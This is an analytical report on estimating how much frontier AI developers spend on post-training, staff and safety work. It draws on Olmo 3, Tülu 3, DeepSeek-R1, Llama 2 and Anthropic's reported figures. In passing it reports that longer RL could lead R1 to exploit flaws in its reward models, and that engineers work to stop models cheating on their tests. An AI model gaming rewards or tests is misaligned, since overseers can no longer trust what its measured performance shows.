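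Advertisements for permanent jobs show which skills a company wants and what it will pay for them. Mechanize, which reportedly works with Anthropic, has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000 to build environments. Barber and Denain cite job advertisements from xAI and Anthropic as evidence that both companies build environments themselves. An estimator can conclude that developers spend some money on building environments in-house and that the engineers who do this work are expensive.

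Job advertisements don't show how many people a company hires. One advertisement may fill twenty positions or none, and a company may leave it up for months to collect applications. Counting advertisements over time can show that a team is growing, but not how large it is. Advertised salary ranges usually leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a company like Anthropic. The top of the range also overstates the average salary, since few applicants get it.

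Recruiters also have reasons to exaggerate. Handshake's advertisement gives its run rate and monthly payments to persuade people to join. Those numbers are somewhat credible because they agree with The Information's reporting and Handshake's net revenue, but they would be weak evidence alone.

### Calculating staff costs

The formula for staff is simple:

staff cost = people × share of time on post-training × years × cost per person-year

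The cost per person-year should include salary, benefits, overheads and, unless the estimate is for cash only, shares. Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending, so there is no published total to divide by headcount.

The available headcount is for the whole company. Zvi Mowshowitz, citing the share filing, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The table is based on the assumption that 5–15% of them worked on post-training.

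| Input | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| People on post-training | 265 | 795 |
| Share of time | 70% | 100% |
| Cost per person-year | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Cost per year** | **$74 million** | **$795 million** |

Only the headcount is published. The 5–15% share is a guess, based on little more than Lambert's estimate that Meta had about 200 people on post-training for Llama 3.1. The low cost per person is the one used earlier for Meta. The high one, $1 million, is double Mechanize's top salary, to allow for shares and overheads, and could still be too low for senior researchers.

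The date of the headcount also matters, because a company that is hiring quickly has fewer people on average during a year than at the end of it. If Anthropic grew steadily from 3,000 to 5,300 people over a year, the average would be 4,150, and using the year-end headcount would overstate the cost by 28%.

Estimators often use the author list of a technical report to judge a team's size, but this can produce a figure that is far too high or too low. A list may include people who worked on pre-training, computing infrastructure or safety tests, and it counts someone who helped for a week the same as someone who worked on the project all year. If 50 of a report's 200 authors worked on post-training full-time for a year and the rest gave it a tenth of their time, the total is 65 person-years. Multiplying the annual cost per person by 200 would then overstate the staff cost about threefold. Other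 lists are too short because they leave out managers, recruiters, people who left before publication and nearly all contractors.

Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, have different faults. Many researchers have no profile or describe their job only as "member of technical staff", which could cover anything from pre-training to product engineering. Former employees may not have updated theirs. Contractors sometimes name the AI developer as their employer even though a supplier pays them, so an estimator who counts their profiles and also uses supplier revenue would count the cost of their work twice.

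Profiles are better for tracking change than for measuring size. If the number of people who mention post-training doubles in a year, the team has probably grown, unless the term has become more fashionable. A statement from someone who has worked at the company is usually better evidence of size than a count of names, especially if it specifies whether the number includes contractors and part-time contributors.

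## How much of post-training is for safety

Even a complete post-training budget doesn't show how much a developer spent on making its model behave as intended, because the same training runs usually also teach the model to reason, write code and use tools.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward at the end of the model's second RL stage as a sum of three parts: one for correct reasoning, one for answering general questions well (including safely), and one for staying in a single language. DeepSeek trained the same weights on all three at once in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates, so any split of those GPU-hours between them is a convention. The language part is also hard to classify. It slightly lowered R1's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the answers easier to read. It helps make the model behave as people want, though few would call it safety.

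A single training example can also serve several aims. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues wanted answers to dangerous prompts to address any immediate safety concern, explain the risks, and then give more information if possible. Training on such answers teaches the model caution, tone and helpfulness together. Both answers were safe in 47% of Meta's safety comparisons, and annotators chose a safe answer over an unsafe one in only 18%.

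Training without safety data can also change a model's safety. Olmo 3's RL data has no safety category, but Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7B Think model's safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during RL. Tülu 3 8B's safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5 in an RL stage that covered only mathematics and following precise instructions.

### Safety examples in open models

Ai2 publishes its training data by category, so anyone can count the safety examples. The counts below come from the *Tulu 3* technical report (2024) and from Ettinger and colleagues.

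| Training data | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3, DPO (both sizes combined) | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, SFT | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
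| Olmo 3 Think, RL | none labelled | 104,869 | 0% |

Safety data's share of the SFT mixture fell from 11.8% for Tülu 3 to 5.1% for Olmo 3 Instruct, mostly because the rest of the mixture grew to about two and a half times its size. Ai2 reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts and hardly cut the amount of safety data.

The safety label is also fairly broad. One of the three sources, CoCoNot, includes incomplete requests and unanswerable questions, along with harmless prompts meant to keep the model from refusing too much. The 0% for RL, however, may be slightly too low. Ai2 drew 7,129 of the RL chat prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data, and if its filters kept the original proportions, about 840 of those were safety prompts.

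Meta's figures for Llama 2 are rougher. Touvron and colleagues write that they collected "only a few thousand" safety demonstrations before switching to comparisons. If that means 2,000–5,000 of the 27,540 SFT examples, 7–18% were for safety. Meta didn't give a similar breakdown of its 1.42 million comparisons, but one of its experiments used about 0.1 million safety samples and 0.9 million helpfulness samples. At that ratio, Meta would have bought roughly 140,000 safety comparisons, costing $0.7–2.8 million at Lambert's $5–20 each.

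Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. Safety therefore accounts for half of the reward models, but a much smaller share of their training data. If 10% of Meta's comparisons were for safety, then under its mixing rules the safety model would have been trained on about 200,000 comparisons and the helpfulness model on 2.6 million, so safety's share would be 7–8%.

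### From examples to tokens, hours and money

Training compute depends on the number of tokens, and examples differ greatly in length. DeepSeek's SFT data for R1 has no safety category, but it has a general category that covers writing, role-play and factual questions. General examples average 1,420 tokens, compared with 6,094 for mathematics, and make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens. Safety answers are probably short as well, especially refusals. For a reasoning model, safety's share of the examples could easily overstate its share of the compute by a factor of three or four.

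Safety's share of R1's post-training varies widely by measure. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the RL data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, or about 8% of all prompts. Safety also accounts for 62% of the examples that trained the two reward models (106,000 of 172,000), but DeepSeek used those models only in the last 400 updates. At R1-Zero's rate of 9.7 GPU-hours per update, 400 updates would take about 3,900 GPU-hours, or 2.6% of R1's stated 147,000. Safety alone would account for less than that, because the same updates also trained reasoning and helpfulness.

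DeepSeek had a technical reason to keep R1's training against the reward models short. It found that longer training could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the reward models instead of improving. A low safety share of compute therefore doesn't prove that a developer gives safety low priority.

The price of an example varies too. Meta paid trained annotators to write prompts to provoke unsafe answers, covering different types of harm and styles of attack. Ai2 took its safety prompts from existing datasets or generated them with GPT models, which must have cost far less per prompt.

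Some safety spending is part of the cost of serving customers rather than of training. DeepSeek rates R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably safer with a separate risk control system that runs while the model serves customers.

### Three definitions and a worked example

The simplest definition of the safety share is the fraction of training data with a safety label. This fraction is easy to calculate for an open model, but it has all the problems above.

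Safety spending can also be defined as the extra cost of including safety training in a run. Ai2 compared SFT with and without safety data for Tülu 3's 8B model. Without the data, the safety score dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, and most other skills stayed about the same. *Tulu 3* reports that the final SFT run took six hours on 32 H100s, or 192 GPU-hours, a quarter of what Lambert's interview implied. If time is proportional to the number of examples, the safety data added 23 GPU-hours, which cost about $45. For the 70B model, which took 50 hours on 64 chips, the same calculation gives about $760.

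Of the three definitions, this is the closest to what people usually mean by the cost of safety, but the $45 excludes collecting the data and deciding how much of it to use. Meta trained six variants of Llama 2 with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its safety data. Together they used about 5.6 million samples, 56 times the 0.1 million safety samples in a single full run.

The comparison also leaves out safety that a model picks up from other data. Tülu 3's 8B model still scored 74.7 on safety when trained with no safety data, almost the same as Meta's 8B chat model at 75.2. This may be because many of its remaining training examples had answers from GPT-4o or other commercial models, which had already gone through safety training.

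The extra spending on safety also affects a model's other abilities. When Ai2 added safety data to a small reasoning mixture while developing Olmo 3, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, rose from 19.0 to 33.0. In a similar experiment for the Instruct model, a coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Anyone estimating the cost of safety would have to decide whether to subtract something for the gain in chat and add something for the loss in coding.

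A third possible definition is the share of staff who work on safety. It includes the people who write guidelines and design tests, whom the other two definitions leave out. But the count depends on how the organisation chart classifies people. A safety team may spend half its time on other things, and an engineer on a coding team may spend months stopping the model from cheating on its tests.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on post-training: $40 million on compute, $20 million on data and $40 million on 100 staff. It trains on a million examples, 100,000 of them labelled as safety. Safety examples average 1,000 tokens and the others 5,000, so safety examples make up 2.2% of the tokens. All examples cost the same to buy, and 15 of the staff are on a safety team.

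| Definition | Calculation | Safety share | Implied cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Labelled data | 100,000 of 1,000,000 examples | 10% | $10 million |
| Extra cost of including safety data | 2.2% of compute plus 10% of data | 2.9% | $2.9 million |
| Staff | 15 of 100 people | 15% | $15 million |

The three definitions give safety shares that differ by a factor of five, even though every input is known exactly. If the developer also spent $5 million on making its coding tasks harder to cheat, that money might not count as safety spending under any of them, even though the work improves both the model's honesty and its code. Anyone who quotes a safety share should also state the definition used.

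### Safety research and developers' pledges

Most of the figures that closed developers have published cover safety research rather than safety training. Safety training changes the model that customers will use. Safety research is work on better methods and ways to detect problems, often for future models, and may never be applied to a released model.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces later risk, so it doesn't include training a product to refuse bad requests. Gan finds that committing a fixed share of compute to safety research in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capability. Safety work in post-training often does advance capability.

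OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort over four years. OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute as well.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20% and repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

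The gap between 20% and 1–2% is probably smaller than it looks, because the two percentages seem to have different bases. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not 20% of all its future compute. Spread evenly over four years, the pledge comes to 5% of the 2023 amount each year, or 2.5% of OpenAI's total compute if that total doubled. The refused requests still suggest that OpenAI fell short of the pledge.

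Anthropic more recently published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The same article gives 12% for R&D driven by AI. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* appears to merge the two figures, reporting that 6–12% of Anthropic's computing goes to "safety monitoring". The EconoTimes version is more specific and a better basis for an estimate.

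If 6% also held for the first half of 2026, it would be about $360 million of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for training, research and internal use. The 6% comes from one week's allocation and isn't a share of post-training. Applying it to a post-training budget would assume that safety work is spread evenly across Anthropic's R&D, which there is no reason to expect. Anthropic also expects its measurements to shift if developers agree to slow down.

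### Two readings of a rising budget

If a developer's post-training budget doubles between models, the total alone doesn't show why. Alignment may have become harder, so that the developer needs more data, testing and retraining to get the same behaviour, or the developer may be spending more on capability, with longer RL on code, mathematics and office work.

Ai2's record fits the view that post-training budgets are growing to improve capability. Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, the SFT mixture grew by 1.2 million examples, while the number of safety examples fell by 688. RL, the most expensive part of Olmo 3 Think's post-training, used no labelled safety data. But Ai2 doesn't face the same commercial and legal pressure as a company with a billion users, so a frontier developer's budget could be growing for different reasons.

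A flat safety budget doesn't show that alignment is staying easy, either. Olmo 3's final 7B Think model scored 70.7 on safety, compared with 87.6 for the 7B Instruct model. The gap might mean reasoning models need more safety training, but either of two differences in training could also explain it. Instruct started from Think's SFT model and then trained on more safety examples. Ai2 also took Think's safety answers from DeepSeek-R1, which is only moderately safe itself.

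The measurements below would help to separate the two readings, if a developer published them for several models in a row.

| Measurement | If alignment is getting harder | If the developer is buying capability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data needed to reach a fixed safety score | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Extra cost of a run with safety training | Rises | Stays about the same |
| GPU-hours on tasks with no safety purpose | Stay about the same | Rise |
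| Fall in safety scores during capability training | Grows | Stays about the same |

Meta's six variants of Llama 2 provide the first measurement, for one model. Repeating that experiment on each new model would show whether the amount of safety data needed is growing. The safety test has to stay the same each time, because a developer may also spend more to meet a higher standard.

The safety score of Tülu 3's 8B model fell from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 85.5 after the later stages of post-training. If longer capability training causes larger drops, developers will have to spend more on repairing them, and part of the cost of alignment will result from capability training.

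GPU-hours by purpose are the hardest of these to collect. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every workload and classify it as capabilities work or not. In their illustration, capabilities R&D takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% under an agreed slowdown. Some runs, such as R1's second RL stage, belong partly in both classes, so the rule for mixed runs could move a large share of the total. A figure for the extra compute used in safety training may be easier to obtain. Anthropic already trains helpful-only versions of its models, and could start by publishing the GPU-hours for one of them beside those for the released model.

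## Combining the evidence into a range

Until a developer publishes its GPU-hours for post-training, an outsider has to estimate its budget from training recipes, financial accounts and suppliers' figures. These sources cover different companies, years and parts of the cost, so the result will be a wide range. The range can still be useful if the estimator states which numbers came from the developer.

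### The procedure

1. Fix the scope. Decide whether the figure covers one model or a company's spending over a period, and whether it includes experiments, staff and bought data.
2. Make at least two estimates that start from different evidence, such as company accounts and a training recipe.
3. Convert them to the same unit and the same period.
4. Carry a low and a high value through every step.
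5. Compare the result with the ceiling from the company's accounts.
6. Trace every input to its origin, and count inputs with the same origin once.

The period an estimate covers matters a great deal when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to You's analysis, so it doubles every six months. An estimate for the wrong half-year could be off by a factor of two, even with no other errors.

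Prices also change between periods. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its spending in early 2026 therefore largely reflects prices agreed in 2024 and 2025, before it made costlier short-term purchases in the third quarter.

The simplest method for the fourth step is to multiply all the low values together, then all the high values. This gives the widest possible range, which overstates the uncertainty if the inputs are independent, because they are unlikely to all be extreme at once. Drawing the inputs at random many times, as Denain and Wu did, gives a narrower and more realistic range, but that range is too narrow if one mistake affects several inputs.

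If an estimate exceeds the ceiling, the estimator should look for the input that is wrong instead of cutting the range off at the ceiling.

### When several sources are really one

Sources that give the same figure may all have taken it from one place. Epoch AI took its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending from reporting by The Information. ZeroHedge, a financial news site, wrote about Epoch AI's chart, and a blog reposted that article as *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). All three pages depend on The Information's access to Anthropic's projections, but someone searching for Anthropic's research spending could mistake them for three independent sources.

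The reposted article keeps the warning that the Anthropic figures are more speculative than those for MiniMax and Z.ai, but other copies drop such qualifications. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its total development compute was probably higher. AIGazine's *Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5* restated this as GPT-5 using "less total compute power", which is close to the opposite of Epoch AI's view of the total.

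It is harder to notice that estimates share a source when the shared number is an input to someone else's calculation. Denain and Wu's 9.6% share for OpenAI's final runs depends on an estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also relies on media reporting for its conclusion that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments.

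A footnote in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the $5 billion. The Information had reported $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", an accounting charge that spreads the cost of chips over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which implies $2 billion of chips and $5 billion in total. Every estimate that uses the 9.6% share for final runs depends on this way of counting chip costs. With a four-year period, the total would be $7 billion and the share 6.9%. Counting only the $1 billion charge, as a company's expense accounts would, gives a total of $4 billion and a share of 12%.

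Borrowed ratios can also make two methods agree when neither uses any evidence about the company. Suppose one analyst multiplies Anthropic's R&D compute by 21.4%, post-training's share of all GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 project. Another multiplies it by three Olmo 3 ratios: final runs' share of all GPU-hours (17.8%), post-training's share of final-run hours (9.3%), and the factor by which including experiments increases post-training hours (12.9). Those ratios multiply to 21.4%, so the two estimates will agree whatever Anthropic does. The agreement would be informative only if at least one analyst used a number from Anthropic or another developer.

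### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the most useful outside guess at how a frontier developer divides a final training run between pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI put RL at 10–200% of pre-training compute and estimated a median of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the two combined. Even if that total is right, RL could have used anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (at 10%) to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (at 200%), a sevenfold difference.

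Epoch AI was more confident that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5's pre-training would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept increasing compute at the same rate as in earlier generations. Epoch AI's median compute estimate for the whole model is a twentieth of that.

Epoch AI argues that post-training had become the better investment. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute could improve performance at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

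This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or train a small model for much longer. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked time. More RL would have required more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and more tasks, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. In the Transformer article, Epoch AI's Josh You suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

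Epoch AI illustrates the saving with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5, compared with $20 million and $2 million for a model that performs as well. These aren't estimates of what GPT-5 cost. At 30% utilisation on H100s and $2 per GPU-hour, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $94 million, over four times the example's $22 million. If part of that compute was RL at 3% utilisation, the cost would be much higher.

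Later evidence mostly supports the argument about post-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while o3 scored 149. So before it released GPT-5, OpenAI had already seen a smaller base model with heavy RL beat a larger model.

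However, a developer can reach the same loss with less compute by improving its data or methods, and Mowshowitz warns that scores also depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens. OpenAI's curve is therefore consistent with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't confirm it. The curve also doesn't show where in the 10–200% range GPT-5's RL fell.

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would grow from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025 now looks a little low. OpenAI's audited accounts show R&D payments of $10.59 billion to Microsoft alone, most of which probably paid for computing. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since trained a new base model, and its pre-training loss has improved a lot since GPT-5.3, but OpenAI hasn't published the FLOP figures needed to check this prediction.

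### A worked case: Anthropic in the first half of 2026

This range covers Anthropic's spending on post-training compute in the first six months of 2026. The calculation starts from the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for training, research and internal use, and treats it as the upper limit. The real total could be as high as $6.57 billion, which would raise every result below by 11%.

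If RL costs r times as much as pre-training, its share of the cost of a final run is r / (1 + r). That share is 9% when r is 0.1 and 67% when r is 2.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| R&D compute | $5.93 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Final runs as a share of R&D compute | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| Cost of final runs | $0.57 billion | $1.34 billion |
| Cost of RL relative to pre-training | 10% | 200% |
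| Post-training's share of final runs | 9% | 67% |
| **Post-training in final runs** | **$50 million** | **$890 million** |

The high figure is about 17 times the low one. If we instead draw both inputs at random, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is about $270 million and the middle 90% of results fall between about $80 million and $650 million. The calculation covers only RL, not SFT or preference tuning. Those are probably small, since RL took 84% of the final post-training hours for Olmo 3's 32B Think model.

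The weakest step is applying Epoch AI's ratio to dollars, because Epoch estimated it for FLOP. If RL ran at 3% utilisation and pre-training at 30%, RL would account for 50–95% of a final run's cost, or $0.28–1.28 billion. The 10–200% range is still reasonable for cost because other evidence falls within it. RL for Olmo 3's 32B Think model, including the later extension, took 13–20% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. DeepSeek put post-training at over 10% of pre-training cost for V3.2, and xAI described Grok 4's RL as on the scale of pre-training.

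Applying Olmo 3's 21.4% directly to the $5.93 billion instead gives about $1.3 billion. This is nearly five times the other estimate's median, but the two are compatible because the $50–890 million covers only the runs that produced released models, whereas the $1.3 billion also covers experiments, failed runs and rejected candidates.

The two estimates must cover the same scope to be comparable. Final post-training runs took 1.7% of all GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 project. Applying that share to Anthropic gives about $100 million, near the lower end of the $50–890 million range. A frontier developer with longer RL runs should spend more than that, so the estimates are compatible.

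Multiplying $890 million by Olmo 3's development multiplier of 12.9 gives $11.5 billion, almost twice the $5.93 billion ceiling, so Anthropic can't have had both such expensive final runs and such a high multiplier. It is safer to assume that Anthropic's experiments were divided between pre-training and post-training in the same proportions as its final runs. Post-training would then account for 9–67% of the $5.93 billion, or $0.5–4.0 billion, with a middle value of about $1.8 billion. Ai2 devoted a larger share of its experiments than of its final runs to post-training, which suggests the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because part of the $5.93 billion paid for Anthropic's own use of Claude, some of which had nothing to do with training.

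Nearly every number in this calculation comes from outside Anthropic.

| Assumption | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $5.93 billion of R&D compute | Tom's Hardware, from Anthropic's filing | Includes internal use of Claude, and the cost of free users is a guess |
| Final runs at 9.6% | OpenAI in 2024, from press reports | Depends on how Epoch AI treated the cost of chips |
| Final runs at 22.6% | MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | Depends on a guess about a video model |
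| RL at 10–200% of pre-training | Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 | Another company, in 2025, and in FLOP |
| Post-training at 21.4% of all compute | Olmo 3 | Small models and a research institute's budget |
| Experiments divide like final runs | No source | Ai2's experiments didn't |

The calculation also leaves out the delay between spending and release, so dividing the result by the number of Claude models released in those six months would not give a reliable estimate of spending per model.

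The size of Anthropic's chip fleet gives a rough check on the starting point of $8.95 billion for all compute spending. At $2 per H100-hour, that amount would rent about a million H100s for six months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and says Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025. A million is therefore plausible for Anthropic, though the comparison doesn't test how the company divided its chips between research and customers.

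The compute total doesn't include payments to human data suppliers, so human data is a separate item. The supplier figures gave $100–970 million for a large developer in the same six months. Half of the annual staff estimate adds about $40–400 million. Even the two high values total under $1.4 billion, well below the $3.2–3.8 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D other than computing.

With everything included, the range is about $0.7–5.3 billion for the half-year. Taking a middle value for each part gives about $2.3 billion, or a little under a quarter of Anthropic's total R&D expense. That is a reasonable single guess, but the true figure could easily be half or twice as much.

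### Why public estimates of Claude's compute ran high

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan repeated this and added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, both reported the disclosure, but they relay Anthropic's statements and don't add independent evidence.

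Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of frontier models on LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate now looks too high, and Nesov explained in a reply to backslashN which assumptions might have been wrong.

| Assumption about Opus 4 models | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
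| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Computing capacity for training | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

A model with 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter would train on 78 trillion tokens and take 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The revised figures give 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter as much compute. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute. The 30% cut in parameters roughly halves it again, because with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a smaller model also trains on 30% fewer tokens.

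Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices and its profit on serving customers. If the chips serve customers less efficiently than Nesov assumed, a smaller model can account for the same costs. The number format also affects the estimate because an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Nesov chose the revised values to fit the disclosure, so they could explain the error in the estimate but don't show what actually caused it.

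Other estimates start from the largest model that a company's hardware could serve. In the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI*, one estimate for Anthropic's Mythos is based on the memory of Google's newest chips and gives perhaps 10 trillion total parameters, with about 800 billion to 1.2 trillion active. Compute at the top of that active range is 2.25 times compute at the bottom if tokens rise in proportion to size. Hardware also sets only an upper limit, and a developer may choose a much smaller model to make serving cheaper and experiments faster.

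Estimators can also go wrong by assuming that a much better model took much more compute. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, after about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, was confident that growth in training compute wasn't why Anthropic's progress had sped up.

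Anthropic had made a similar correction before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed the company's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Two corrections in the same direction suggest that outsiders tend to overestimate Claude's training compute, though a company is more likely to correct figures that make its models look expensive.

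The December disclosure covers only "most" models, so some could have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov still guesses that the larger Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Outsiders who overestimated how much computation Anthropic's final training runs used didn't necessarily overestimate its spending. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025 was 7% too low. If the spending estimates were about right but the final runs were smaller than people thought, more of the money went to experiments, serving customers or inefficient work such as generating rollouts.

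The 10²⁶ FLOP limit also helps to test the $0.57–1.34 billion range for final runs. At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a model trained at the limit would cost about $190 million, so the range would cover three to seven such models. If RL made up a tenth of the FLOP and ran at 3% utilisation, each model would cost about $360 million, with more than half of that going to RL, and the range would cover two to four. Many Claude models took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some may share a base model, so the lower half of the range seems more likely unless Anthropic's RL is very inefficient.

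### Which missing figures matter most

The table ranks the missing inputs to the Anthropic estimate by how much uncertainty each adds to the all-inclusive range of $0.7–5.3 billion.

| Missing figure | Current range | Uncertainty it adds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Post-training's share of R&D compute, experiments included | 9–67% | $3.4 billion |
| Payments for human data and environments | $0.10–0.97 billion | $0.9 billion |
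| Cost of post-training staff | $0.04–0.40 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total R&D compute | $5.93–6.57 billion | $0.2 billion |

The last row assumes that post-training takes 31% of R&D compute, the middle value used above. This share matters more than the other three inputs combined, so an estimator with limited time should look for evidence on it first. For example, a former employee's statement about RL GPU-hours would be more useful than an exact count of the post-training team.

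The ratio of RL to pre-training adds the most uncertainty to the estimate for final runs alone. Fixing it at its middle value of about 45% would narrow the range from $50–890 million to about $180–410 million, while fixing the share of final runs at its middle value of about 15% would narrow it only to $80–580 million.

Anthropic has much of this information and has shown it to outsiders. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, lists the data METR saw, including measurements of pre-training, RL and the training compute in each area. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the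 details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That argument applies much more to the methods behind Anthropic's progress than to the figure this estimate needs most, post-training's share of compute over a past six-month period.
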